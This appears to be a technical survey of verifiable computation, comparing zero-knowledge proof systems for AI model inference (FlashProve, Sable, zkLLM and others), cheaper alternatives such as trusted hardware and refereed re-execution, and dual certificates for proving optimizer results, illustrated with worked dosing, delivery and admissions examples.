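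The outer proof must be an argument of knowledge, which shows that the prover knows an acceptable inner proof. Proving only that one exists would be worthless, because convincing inner proofs of false statements exist even though nobody can find them. The theoretical security guarantee weakens as layers are added. If an extractor has to run the prover 1,000 times for one layer, it has to run it a billion times for three. Thaler notes that nobody can prove deep recursion sound in the usual way, although working systems use it.

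The outer system also adds its own assumptions. Polygon Hermez, a blockchain project, wraps a FRI-based proof in Groth16 to get a tiny proof, but this requires a trusted setup and removes the protection against quantum computers. If the outer proof is zero-knowledge, the inner one doesn't have to be, because only the company sees it.

For hash-based proofs, most of the difficulty is in expressing the hash function as equations. Solberg cut the verifier's hashing for a 4,096-token proof from 17.8 million to 4.2 million calls of BLAKE3's basic step, and built a circuit for that step. Proving the constraints for these calls would take about 12 seconds at the reported 2.8 microseconds per call. Other systems switch to hash functions designed for such equations, but Solberg kept BLAKE3 to avoid relying on a second hash function. The rest of Sable's recursive layer doesn't exist yet.

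Recursion can also split the proof of a long calculation into stages. Each proof covers one stage and shows that the previous stage's proof was valid, so checking the last proof is enough to verify the whole run. Separate machines can also prove separate parts of a model, and one outer proof can cover them all.

### When secrecy is worth its price

People often call any succinct proof a "ZK proof". *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)*, published by the cryptocurrency venture-capital fund a16z crypto, lists this misconception first. A buyer with secret weights should check whether a product's proofs are zero-knowledge or only succinct, because a short proof can still leak information about the weights.

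Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs made with Sable would be enough to expose a closed model's weights. A service that made one proof per second would reach that number in under six hours.

Zero knowledge adds computation and can also limit how long a commitment lasts. According to Solberg, FlashProve's hiding commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At one batch per second, it would run out in about eight days. The provider would then need a new commitment and have to convince its customers that the weights haven't changed. Sable's plain Merkle root has no such limit.

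With an open model, the plain version is the better choice for a hospital that checks its own results, because the weights don't need to be hidden. But Sable's proofs reveal values from the model's intermediate calculations, which depend on the patient's measurements. A hospital that wants to give a proof to an outsider without disclosing those measurements therefore needs zero knowledge even for an open model.

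## What it costs to prove a neural network's output, and what cheaper evidence offers

Proving an output takes much longer than computing it. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) ran the language model GPT-2 on a machine with 192 processor cores and got a response for 64 tokens in 94.55 milliseconds. Proving that response on the same machine with zkGPT, a 2025 system, took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, have brought this ratio below 100 for far larger models.

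### From image classifiers to language models

SafetyNets (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) worked only for networks built entirely from additions and multiplications to suit the GKR protocol. These networks squared a value wherever an ordinary network would apply a function that needs a comparison. zkCNN (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) removed that restriction and also hid the weights. It used a special sum-check for convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image. zkCNN proved one run of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 15 million parameters, in 88.3 seconds.

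zkLLM extended the approach to language models in 2024. It uses the sum-check protocol for matrix products, lookups for steps such as rounding, and a separate protocol for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. It could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, which is about half that size. The proof took 388.3 seconds to make and 2.36 seconds to check, and its size was 183 kilobytes.

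These older times may not all cover a complete run. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as covering only certain components, such as softmax. But Solberg, who developed Sable, treats zkLLM as a proof of whole models. Times also depend on the set-up. Solberg cites about 22 seconds for zkGPT on GPT-2, compared with 147.7 seconds in Sanjaya and colleagues' test.

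DeepProve covers every token of the output. Like Sable, it checks the finished text instead of repeating the generation loop inside the circuit. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

Adding processor cores to a single machine helps much less. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT stops getting faster beyond 16 threads because the cores wait for data from memory. zkGPT's memory use rises from 240.5 gigabytes for 64 tokens to 532.4 gigabytes for 256. Their own system, zkComposer, splits the model into groups of consecutive layers and proves each group separately. Neighbouring proofs share one commitment to the values passed between their groups, so a prover cannot claim one output for a group and feed different values into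 the next.

The prover makes these commitments in order and can then make all the proofs at once. With 12 groups and 192 cores, zkComposer is up to 4.83 times faster than zkGPT, and splitting the input as well raises the maximum speed-up to 6.84 times. A smaller machine can instead make the proofs one after another, which reduces peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1. But even with a 6.84-fold speed-up, the 64-token proof would take about 22 seconds, more than 200 times as long as generating the response.

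Companies have started to sell the idea too. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a start-up called Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026. Its published results, which it labelled alpha, were for a single graphics processor (GPU). It limited its proofs to about 16,000 tokens and to models that use whole-number matrix multiplication.

### FlashProve: a 400-billion-parameter model on one GPU

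FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, proves Llama 4 Maverick's output at about 110 tokens per second on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). That is about 51 seconds per token, compared with 9 milliseconds for FlashProve.

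The prover's work depends on how many parameters each token uses. Many blocks in Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, contain a large set of alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Each token therefore uses about 16 or 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, and the proof has to cover only the router's choice and the chosen experts' calculations. If every token used all 400 billion, the prover would have roughly 25 times as much work.

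FlashProve also makes its proofs after the replies are finished, and in batches. Once the text exists, the prover can process all its positions together, much as a model reads a prompt. The batch size makes a large difference:

| Requests per batch (1,024 tokens each) | Tokens proved per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s | 9.2 s |
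| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

These times are roughly 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. If this pattern holds, even an enormous batch could not push the rate much above 145 tokens per second. Batches of 64 are also unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards, according to the project's performance guide, which Razzaq cites.

Batching delays the proof. The hospital would see "40 mg" straight away but wait almost four minutes for the proof. The company could prove that request alone in about a minute, but would use more than six times as much GPU time on it.

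FlashProve's third design choice is to keep the model's weights in the computer's main memory and load them onto the GPU in layer-sized segments. At 4 bits each, 400 billion weights fill about 200 gigabytes, far more than the GPU can hold. With this design, making a proof takes about 290 gigabytes of main memory and only one GPU, although Pogorelec reports that the comparison with normal serving used eight GPUs.

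In that comparison, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Song describes the baseline as prefill, the stage in which a model reads a text in one pass. Writing text token by token normally takes more GPU time per token than reading it, so the ratio should be lower when most of the tokens are in a long reply.

A proof is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, so an ordinary computer can check it nearly as fast as a server. The customer also downloads 6.5 megabytes once for each commitment to the weights.

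The provider needs about 39 minutes to make that commitment, which can be used for only about 16 million requests when they are handled in batches of 24. That would last a single GPU nearly five years, but a service with 1,000 such GPUs would reach the limit in less than two days.

### Sable: a whole reply for about six cents

Sable proves all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, an Nvidia workstation GPU. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents at public rental prices, which implies a rental rate of about $2.50 an hour and a proving cost of about $16 per million tokens.

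Memory was again the main obstacle. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, the prover has to commit to a witness of about 600 billion numbers, which would fill 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. One layer's share is only about 38 gigabytes, but the prover needs the numbers twice. It has to commit to them all before it can derive the challenges from hashes, and then use them again in the proof, which runs backwards from the output to the input.

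Sable therefore goes through the model twice and holds at most one layer's witness at a time. On the first pass, it computes and commits to each layer. On the second, it starts at the last layer, recomputes the values it did not keep, and proves them. Recomputing adds little time by comparison, because a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model in Solberg's own serving software.

Sable also saves time by keeping the GPU busy. Each round of a sum-check needs a new hash before the next round can start, so Sable calculates the hashes on the GPU, which would otherwise have to wait for the main processor every round. It records the GPU's instructions for one middle layer and replays them for the others, which all have the same structure. Both Sable and FlashProve also gain speed from using a small prime.

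Proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens together takes 253 seconds, or 63 seconds each. Proving one sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total, takes 398 seconds. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. At 16,384 tokens, attention makes up about half of the work.

Using a mixture-of-experts model reduces Sable's proving time surprisingly little. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token, but proving 4,096 tokens takes 84.7 seconds, compared with 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters. Solberg lists making proofs more efficient per active parameter as future work.

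A single processor core takes about 19 seconds to check the proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes (about 141 megabytes), more than seven times the size of a FlashProve proof.

### One comparison in common units

When systems prove models of different sizes, multiplying the tokens proved per GPU-second by the number of parameters each token uses gives a fairer comparison than tokens per second alone. FlashProve proves 111 tokens per GPU-second, and each token uses 16 billion parameters, which gives about 1.8 trillion.

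| Proof | Tokens per GPU-second | Active parameters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 111 | 16 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| FlashProve, one request | 17 | 16 billion | 0.28 trillion |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, one sequence of 4,096 | 44 | 32 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, four sequences of 4,096 | 65 | 32 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, one sequence of 16,384 | 41 | 32 billion | 1.3 trillion |
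| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B, one sequence of 4,096 | 48 | 3.3 billion | 0.16 trillion |

The two systems are about equally fast by this measure, except on Sable's mixture of experts. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, which puts zkLLM at about 0.03 trillion.

The measure leaves out the work of comparing tokens in attention, which does not depend on the number of parameters. This favors FlashProve, whose requests have only 1,024 tokens. The measure also doesn't count the extra work of hiding the weights, which FlashProve does and Sable doesn't. And it treats a second on an H100 as equal to a second on a workstation GPU.

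The largest distortion comes from what each system checks. FlashProve's rate counts every token the prover processes, but a default proof covers only one. If the dosing company's reply has 97 tokens, proving it would take 97 default proofs, or about 890 seconds of GPU time in full batches. One Sable proof covers the same reply after a 4,000-token prompt and takes 92.5 seconds. FlashProve's optional setting covers a stored reply in one proof but applies a looser criterion.

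### Is this cheap enough to sell?

In September 2026, proofs of inference seemed commercially impractical for leading AI models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty ways of governing AI systems in use, and rated these proofs "requires R&D" (roughly 5 to 10 years). Ansari noted that researchers had demonstrated them only on small models, and that the overhead at the scale of leading models was "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability". None of the four large providers in the survey offered them.

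Anthropic released FlashProve less than eight weeks later, so the point about small models no longer holds. But proving every reply would still take 72 to 94 extra GPUs for every GPU that answers customers, which would make a cheap chatbot too expensive to run.

The hospital, by contrast, can easily afford to prove a dosing recommendation. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the GPU time for a FlashProve proof of one request costs about 0.8 cents, and a Sable proof of a request four times as long costs 6.4 cents. Ansari's judgment is therefore out of date for short, valuable answers but still fairly accurate for mass-market services.

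Long inputs are still expensive to prove. If Sable's times kept growing in the same way, a proof for 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, would take about four hours and cost about $10, with attention accounting for nearly 90% of the work. Neither system has proved anything close to that length. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens, which many ordinary requests exceed, and Anthropic describes its results as "intermediate progress". Both systems also require the company to replace its original model with a whole-number version.

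### Cheaper evidence and whom it asks the customer to trust

Other kinds of evidence avoid most of this computation, but the customer has to trust somebody or accept that some changes will go unnoticed.

| Evidence | Whom the customer must trust | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof | Nobody at the provider, but the cryptography and the verifier program | Whatever the proved statement leaves out |
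| Proofs of randomly chosen replies | As for a full proof, plus whoever makes the random choice | Rare cheating in replies that nobody picks |
| Proof of randomly chosen steps | As for a full proof, plus the published limits on rounding error | Any change below the threshold |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | Forged reports from a chip whose key someone has extracted |
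| Activation fingerprint | A checker who has the weights | Changes as small as ordinary rounding differences |
| Re-execution with a referee | At least one of the parties that run the model, and the referee | Anything on which all of those parties agree |

### Proving only a sample

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to prove only some of the replies. Proving one in 100 would take 0.72 to 0.94 extra GPUs for every GPU that serves customers, and proving one in 1,000 would take fewer than 0.1. The provider has to commit to its record of every reply before anyone chooses which ones to check, because otherwise it could cheat only on the replies that won't be checked.

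Suppose the company uses a cheaper model for 5% of its replies and the hospital demands proofs for 60 random ones. The hospital has more than a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But if the company changed the dose in only one of 10,000 replies, the same 60 checks would have only a 0.6% chance of including it, so sampling works well for monitoring a provider but does little to protect an individual patient.

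FlashProve-Next, Song's design, samples steps within each reply instead. If a share σ of one of its three pools is bad, k random picks from that pool all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ, so a lower threshold needs more samples for the same protection:

| Threshold | Samples in total | Cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
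| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

By the same formula, a 1% threshold would require about 21,700 samples, nearly 70 times the default. A hospital worried about one altered number in a long reply would need an even lower threshold, at which sampling would save little or no work.

The provider can use fewer samples if an outside party supplies the random seed, because the provider then can't keep trying until it gets a favorable selection. Song's version for this case uses 153 samples and has a weaker guarantee, which allows for 2³⁰ attempts and keeps the chance of success below about one in a million.

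Measurements so far don't show that Song's FlashProve-Next takes less computation than a full proof. Its proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450.2 seconds of GPU time with 153 samples. FlashProve needs 9.2 seconds per request for a model that uses 27 times as many parameters per token. FlashProve-Next may compare better on large models, because its work depends mainly on the parts of the model it samples. Song has also not yet completed the argument that this faster version of the prover hides the model's weights.

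A provider could also save work without crossing any threshold by ignoring earlier tokens that barely influence the next one. Dropping them changes the result no more than rounding does, so a check that tolerates rounding must also tolerate this. Song found that a provider that knew in advance which tokens to ignore could save 12 to 15% of the computation at about 4,000 tokens, and 34 to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more number from each attention step reduced these savings to 6 to 8% and 19 to 37%.

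*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes even less computation but does not prove that the sampled steps are representative. The provider puts all the intermediate values of a run into a Merkle tree and reveals only those along a few random paths from the output back to the input. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the whole run took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce its proof. The evidence is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes.

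This method's security relies on the observation that two models that behave differently also produce visibly different intermediate values. Someone might find an exception, and a single check may miss a cheat, so the method suits an auditor who can make many checks and punish a provider that fails one. It also reveals the weights along each opened path, so the dosing company would have to limit how many paths it opens.

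### Trusted hardware

The maker of a trusted chip builds a secret signing key into it. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded and signs a report containing the hash. The hospital checks the signature against the maker's public key and compares the hash with the hash of a program it knows. If that program hashes the weight file before using it, the report also identifies the weights. The model can run in its usual floating-point arithmetic, so it doesn't need a whole-number copy.

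The hospital then relies on the maker to have designed the chip correctly and kept its keys safe. The dosing company also has the machine in its own building. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current chips offer only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. If the company extracted a chip's key, it could sign a report about software that never ran. Tamper-proof enclosures would make this harder, but an independent party has to inspect them. The workshop report also describes today's secure modes as generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

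Ansari estimates that trusted hardware is two to three years away, sooner than proofs. Google and Amazon already rent out machines with secure modes, and Nvidia supports them on the H100 and B200. But none of the four providers in the survey lets customers of its language-model service request a report from this hardware. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, since the technology exists. Song points out that a method tied to particular GPUs does not cover services that run on other chips, such as Google's TPUs.

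### Fingerprints and running the model again

Someone who has the weights can check a reply without a proof by running the model again. TOPLOC, a system from 2025, makes this practical for floating-point models. With each reply, the provider sends a short fingerprint calculated from some of the model's intermediate values. The checker runs the prompt and finished reply through the model in one pass, recalculates those values, and accepts the reply if they match the fingerprint closely enough. This pass takes less time than generating the reply, so the check can use fewer computing resources than the original answer.

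The checker has to allow for ordinary floating-point differences between machines, so a change of about that size can go undetected. Song notes that these methods work only if the checker has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. The hospital has no access to the weights, so it would need an auditor to do the checking and would have to trust the result.

Refereed delegation needs even less trust in any one party. Two or more companies run the same model on the same input, and the customer accepts the answer if they all return the same one. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the whole calculation.

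Suppose one company returns 40 mg and the other 60 mg, after a calculation of 6,208 steps (64 layers for each of 97 tokens). Both have kept a hash of the model's state after every step. The referee asks for the hashes at the halfway point. If they match, the first disagreement comes later, and if they differ, it comes earlier. The referee keeps halving the range, and after 13 questions has found a single step that both companies started from the same state and finished differently. The referee then performs that step itself to see which company made the mistake.

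Running the model at several companies takes two or three times the computing power of a single run, compared with 41 to 94 times for a proof. But every company has to get bit-for-bit identical results, which ordinary GPU software does not guarantee. Verde, a 2025 system of this kind, uses special versions of the model's operations that always calculate in the same order. At least one company also has to be honest and run correct software, because two that collude or share the same faulty software will agree on a wrong answer. Each company also needs the model's weights, so the dosing company would have to hand its model to a competitor or a contractor.

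Re-execution could be possible even for secret weights if it is done on computers with no outside connection. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes this approach for parties who do not trust each other's chips. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization concerned with risks from advanced AI. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic, and the operator commits to the records. Checkers later pick some records at random and repeat those calculations on the isolated computers. The proposal lists zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative for this last step, if they mature enough to become the better choice.

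## Proving an optimizer's answer: replaying the run or certifying the result

A haulage firm that pays for a delivery plan can ask for proof that a stated solver, run on the firm's problem, returned that plan, or for proof that no allowed plan is better. The first is a claim about provenance, like the statements proved for language models, and the second is a claim about quality. For many optimization problems, the quality claim takes much less work to prove, because the prover only has to show that the plan meets certain conditions, not how the solver found it.

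### A plan and three multipliers

Suppose the firm sends x tonnes of freight to one town and y tonnes to another, and earns 3 per tonne on the first route and 2 on the second. It wants to maximize 3x + 2y within three limits, with x and y not negative:

- x + y ≤ 4 (truck space)
- x + 3y ≤ 6 (fuel)
- x ≤ 3 (demand in the first town)

This is a linear program because the objective and the limits contain only multiples of x and y added together. The best plan is x = 3 and y = 1, written (3, 1), and it earns 11.

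No allowed plan earns more than (3, 1). Doubling the truck-space limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding the demand limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. Every allowed plan therefore earns at most 11, which is what (3, 1) earns. A reader can reconstruct this proof from the list of multipliers for the limits, (2, 0, 1), which is called a dual certificate.

To check it, the firm confirms that no multiplier is negative and that the combined inequality counts each tonne at no less than it earns. Here the total for x is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the total for y is 2 + 3·0 = 2, as required. The upper limit is 4·2 + 6·0 + 3·1 = 11. By weak duality, no plan can exceed the limit given by a list that passes these checks. By strong duality, every linear program with a best solution has a list whose limit equals the best value, so an honest prover can always find a certificate.

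Now suppose the company that sells the plan uses a program that makes y as large as possible first, then x. The fuel limit allows y = 2, which leaves no fuel for x, so the program returns (0, 2), worth 4. The company can commit to this program and give a valid proof that it ran it faithfully on the firm's problem, even though the plan earns little more than a third of the best possible value. The company can't certify (0, 2) as the best plan, because it would need a list that gives a limit of 4, and every valid list gives at least 11.

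The certificate doesn't show how the company found the plan. The company may have promised an expensive commercial solver and used a free one, or guessed. A firm that wants the highest earnings has no reason to care, but the procedure can matter when several plans tie for the highest earnings. If the second route paid 9 per tonne instead of 2, (0, 2) and (3, 1) would both earn 18, and the multipliers (0, 3, 0) would certify either. The company could choose whichever suited it. If it had promised to settle ties by lottery, the firm would also need proof that the lottery took place as agreed.

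Multipliers are useful even if the solver stops early. Vielma, Anderson and Huchette (2026), in *Convex duality contracts for production-grade mathematical optimization*, describe how Google's optimization software defines exactly what a returned list of multipliers guarantees. They note that a solver can miss the optimum because of numerical trouble or a time limit. If the solver returns (3, 0), worth 9, together with the multipliers (2, 0, 1), the firm knows that the optimum is worth at most 2 more.

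A similar list can prove that no plan exists. If the firm must also send at least 3 tonnes to the second town, then 3y is at least 9, but the fuel limit keeps it at 6 or less. By Farkas' lemma, any linear system without a solution has multipliers that produce such a contradiction. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) uses these multipliers to prove that a system has no solution while keeping part of the system secret.

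### Why the solver's run is expensive to prove

The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves from one corner of the allowed region to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. In the example, it can go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 1). A computer does this almost instantly, but the system of equations for it is enormous. *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs* (Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that compiling a linear program with three variables and three equations in this way produced over a million multiplication gates.

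They trace most of this to how solvers work. Nobody knows in advance how many steps the simplex method will take, so the equations have to allow for a large maximum. At each step, the program reads table entries whose positions depend on earlier results, and proving such memory accesses takes many extra equations. Solvers also calculate with fractions, and multiplying two fractions can take hundreds of equations. Commercial solvers rely on special processor instructions and outside libraries that the compilers for proof systems don't support, so a developer would first have to write a simpler, slower solver.

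The certificate for the example needs five comparisons for the plan, five for the multipliers and one equation to show that both give 11. All the numbers are small integers, so four binary digits are enough for each comparison. By the earlier count for such comparisons, the certificate takes 51 equations in total, regardless of how many steps the solver took.

### Solving outside the proof

Otti, Angel and colleagues' system, automates this approach. A developer states the problem in a C program or a standard file format, and Otti derives the dual problem, whose solution is the best list of multipliers. An ordinary solver, lp_solve, finds the plan and the multipliers at full speed. Otti turns only the final checks into equations, and the prover supplies the plan and multipliers as part of the witness. The Spartan proof system then produces a zero-knowledge proof without a trusted setup.

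Angel and colleagues tested Otti on 28 linear programs from Netlib, a public collection based on real problems in areas such as finance and resource allocation. The programs ranged in size from afiro, which has 32 variables and took 36,811 constraints, to scsd8, which has 2,750 variables and took 3.6 million constraints. Solving and proving took less than six seconds even for scsd8, and every proof was smaller than 100 kilobytes.

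On average, Otti took 40 times as long as lp_solve needed without a proof. Angel and colleagues compared it with lp_solve because earlier proof systems could not handle even the small Netlib problems. The largest linear program they could prove by replaying a solver had five variables, and Otti was about 100,000 times faster on it. Their timings exclude compilation, which Otti does once per problem.

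Otti also handles semidefinite programs, which engineers use to design trusses and control systems. The unknown is a symmetric matrix X that must be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀXv is at least zero for every vector v. The prover shows this by supplying a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = X, since such an L exists only if X is positive semidefinite. For example, if L has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), then X has rows (4, 2) and (2, 5).

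The rest of the certificate resembles the linear one, but a semidefinite program can have a gap between the best solution and the best upper limit. Otti therefore requires both the original problem and its dual to have solutions strictly inside the allowed region, which rules out a gap. In tests on 11 problems with matrices from 13 × 13 to 16 × 16, Otti needed 3 to 7 million constraints. Solving and proving took a few seconds, about 30 times as long on average as the solver alone. The prototype could not compile problems with more than about 300 matrix entries.

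### Spain's results on the same problems

In 2026, DeStefano and colleagues ran five of the Netlib problems on Otti and on their own system, Spain, whose constraints only have to hold approximately.

| Problem | Solving without a proof | Constraints, Otti → Spain | Prover's time, Otti → Spain | Verifier's time, Otti → Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| afiro | 0.42 ms | 36,800 → 111 | 270 ms → 33 ms | 160 ms → 14 ms |
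| adlittle | 2.5 ms | 181,000 → 292 | 930 ms → 62 ms | 480 ms → 17 ms |
| sc105 | 3.1 ms | 113,000 → 372 | 490 ms → 62 ms | 320 ms → 17 ms |
| scagr7 | 6.2 ms | 229,000 → 455 | 900 ms → 62 ms | 540 ms → 17 ms |
| scsd8 | 300 ms | 3,420,000 → 5,900 | 9.9 s → 320 ms | 8.9 s → 30 ms |

The solving times come from the verifier's slower machine. On the prover's machine, Spain took four times as long as solving the problem directly for scsd8 and 180 times as long for afiro. Running Spain's verifier is faster than solving the problem only for scsd8.

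The whole gain comes from the compact constraints. When DeStefano and colleagues combined Otti's constraints with Spain's proof protocol, proving scsd8 took 120 seconds, far longer than with Otti itself. However, Spain's proofs don't hide the data as Otti's do, so Spain can't yet replace Otti where the problem is secret.

If the problem is public, the firm may not need either system. The table of coefficients for scsd8 has at most 1.1 million entries, so checking a plan and its multipliers directly takes about 2.2 million multiplications. An ordinary processor should do that in a few milliseconds, faster than Spain's verifier. A cryptographic proof is worth having if some of the data is secret, or if the linear program is one step in a longer calculation that also needs proving.

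### Proving the best selection under secret rules

In their slides, Angel and colleagues give an example with secret data. A school commits to its admissions criteria before students apply, then commits to the applications it receives. Finally, it proves that it admitted the best applicants under those criteria, without revealing the criteria or anyone's application.

The slides don't say how the school ranks applicants, but suppose it gives each one a score and wants the highest total. Three people apply for two places and score 90, 80 and 70. The multiplier for the limit on places works as a cut-off score, say 75. Each applicant also has a multiplier for the limit of one place per person, equal to their points above the cut-off, which are 15, 5 and 0. Together, the multipliers give an upper bound on the total score of 2·75 + 15 + 5 = 170, which equals the total of the two best applicants.

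In a zero-knowledge proof, the school keeps the scores, the scoring rule and the multipliers private, as part of the witness. Publishing the multipliers would reveal the cut-off. A rejected applicant learns only that the selection was the best possible under the committed rule. Without the first commitment, the school could read the applications and then write criteria that favor the people it already wanted.

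Angel and colleagues assume that commitments to the correct inputs, here the applications, are available. In practice, every applicant would have to check that the school committed to their real application, for example by receiving a path in a Merkle tree. These checks still would not stop the school from inventing a fourth applicant with a score of 85, who would take the place of the applicant with 80.

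The proof also enforces the criteria exactly as written. The slides' sample rules include a grade average above 3.0, an SAT score above 500 and "sports + music > 1". Their sample applicant, Jane Doe, has an average of 3.5, an SAT score of 720 and one listed activity, sports. If each activity counts as 1, her total is 1, so she fails the last of these rules. The school may have meant "at least one", but it could still prove that rejecting her was correct under the rule as written.

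### What Otti proves about training

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is also an optimizer. It minimizes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its training examples. At each step, it picks some examples at random, computes the gradient of their loss, and uses it to change the model's parameters in the direction that reduces that loss.

There is generally no dual certificate for the result, so Otti instead checks that the gradient of every example is zero at the final parameters, which means further steps would change nothing. Angel and colleagues point out that this check takes one pass through the data. Training a simple classifier on 100,000 examples takes about 50 passes.

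They tested the method on perceptrons, which separate two groups of examples with a straight boundary. Suppose two patients have readings of 1 and 3 and labels of −1 (low risk) and +1 (high risk), and the model's score is the reading minus 2. The scores are then −1 and +1. The hinge loss of an example is 1 minus the product of its label and score, or zero if that would be negative, so both losses are zero. Hinge loss can't be below zero, so no other parameters can give a lower loss on these patients.

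For such a classifier, the proof shows that the committed parameters have zero loss on the committed examples. It does not show whether gradient descent produced the parameters, how long training took or which random seed the company used. The classifier's accuracy on new patients needs a separate proof.

The method works only if some boundary separates the groups perfectly. If a third patient also has a reading of 3 but a label of −1, every classifier has a positive loss. At the best classifier, the examples' gradients cancel out but are not all zero, so an honest prover has no certificate. Minimizing the hinge loss can instead be written as a linear program with one extra variable per example, which has a dual certificate even if some patients end up on the wrong side of the boundary.

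The largest test that Angel and colleagues attempted used a dataset called clean2, with 6,598 examples and 168 features. It needed 9.4 million constraints and ran out of memory, so they checked a random half of the examples instead. Training took 0.48 seconds, the proof 18.2 seconds and verification 1.3 seconds. Across all the datasets, proving took on average about 80 times as long as training without a proof.

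Checking half the examples catches a single bad one only 50% of the time, but if ten are bad, it catches at least one about 99.9% of the time. As with sampled replies, the prover has to commit before the examples to check are chosen. Angel and colleagues expect parameters that pass with a few bad examples to be close to optimal, but have not worked out how close. They also conjecture that a similar certificate exists whenever a theorem guarantees that gradient descent converges quickly.

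Deep networks sometimes fit every training example perfectly, and zero loss is then the best possible result for them too. When the loss is above zero, a zero gradient proves much less. For example, the function w⁴ − 2w² has a zero gradient at w = 0, but its value there is 0, which is worse than at all nearby points and worse than its value of −1 at w = 1.

A company can still replay the training run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves gradient descent on a deep network one iteration at a time, without fixing the number of iterations in advance. The proof shows that the committed model came from correct training on the committed data, but not that its parameters are the best possible fit to that data.

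### Problems without a short certificate

Delivery plans usually involve whole numbers, because a firm can't send two-thirds of a truck. Suppose the freight in the first example comes in one-tonne containers and the fuel limit drops from 6 to 5. With fractions allowed, the best plan sends 3 containers to the first town and ⅔ of a container to the second, and is worth 10⅓. The best whole-number plan sends 3 to the first town and none to the second, and is worth 9. No single list of multipliers can prove that no whole-number plan beats 9, because every valid list gives an upper limit of at least 10⅓.

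The prover can split the problem into two cases. If y = 0, the demand limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 9. If y is at least 1, tripling the fuel limit gives 3x + 9y ≤ 15, and subtracting 7y, which is at least 7, leaves 3x + 2y ≤ 8. Each case has its own certificate, and together they prove that 9 is the best possible value.

A large plan may need a huge number of such cases. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a solver that can write a certificate file for such problems. The file contains the exact problem, the solution and a derivation that combines limits, rounds them where all the values are whole numbers, and merges the cases. A separate program checks the file, and researchers have formally verified one such checker. Writing and checking the file takes no longer than solving the problem.

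SCIP's file is convenient for a firm that is allowed to see the whole problem. To keep the problem secret, the prover would have to put every step of the derivation into a zero-knowledge proof. The computation required would grow with the number of cases, so certifying would lose much of its advantage over replaying. For many other non-convex problems, where a solution can be better than all nearby solutions without being the best overall, nobody knows of a short certificate.

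### Rounding errors and wrong objectives

Solvers usually return rounded multipliers, and a small error can make a certificate false. Suppose the solver returns (1.999, 0, 1) for the original problem. The upper limit is then 10.996, although (3, 1) earns 11. The certificate is invalid because the multipliers value each tonne at 0.001 less than it earns. A verifier that tolerated errors of 0.001 would accept the certificate.

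The possible error grows with the size of the plan. Spain tolerates an error of 2⁻³² per condition in its linear programs, which is harmless for four tonnes but could alone put the upper limit about 0.2 too low in a plan with a billion units. Otti uses fixed-point numbers, which also have limited precision, and treats two values as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance.

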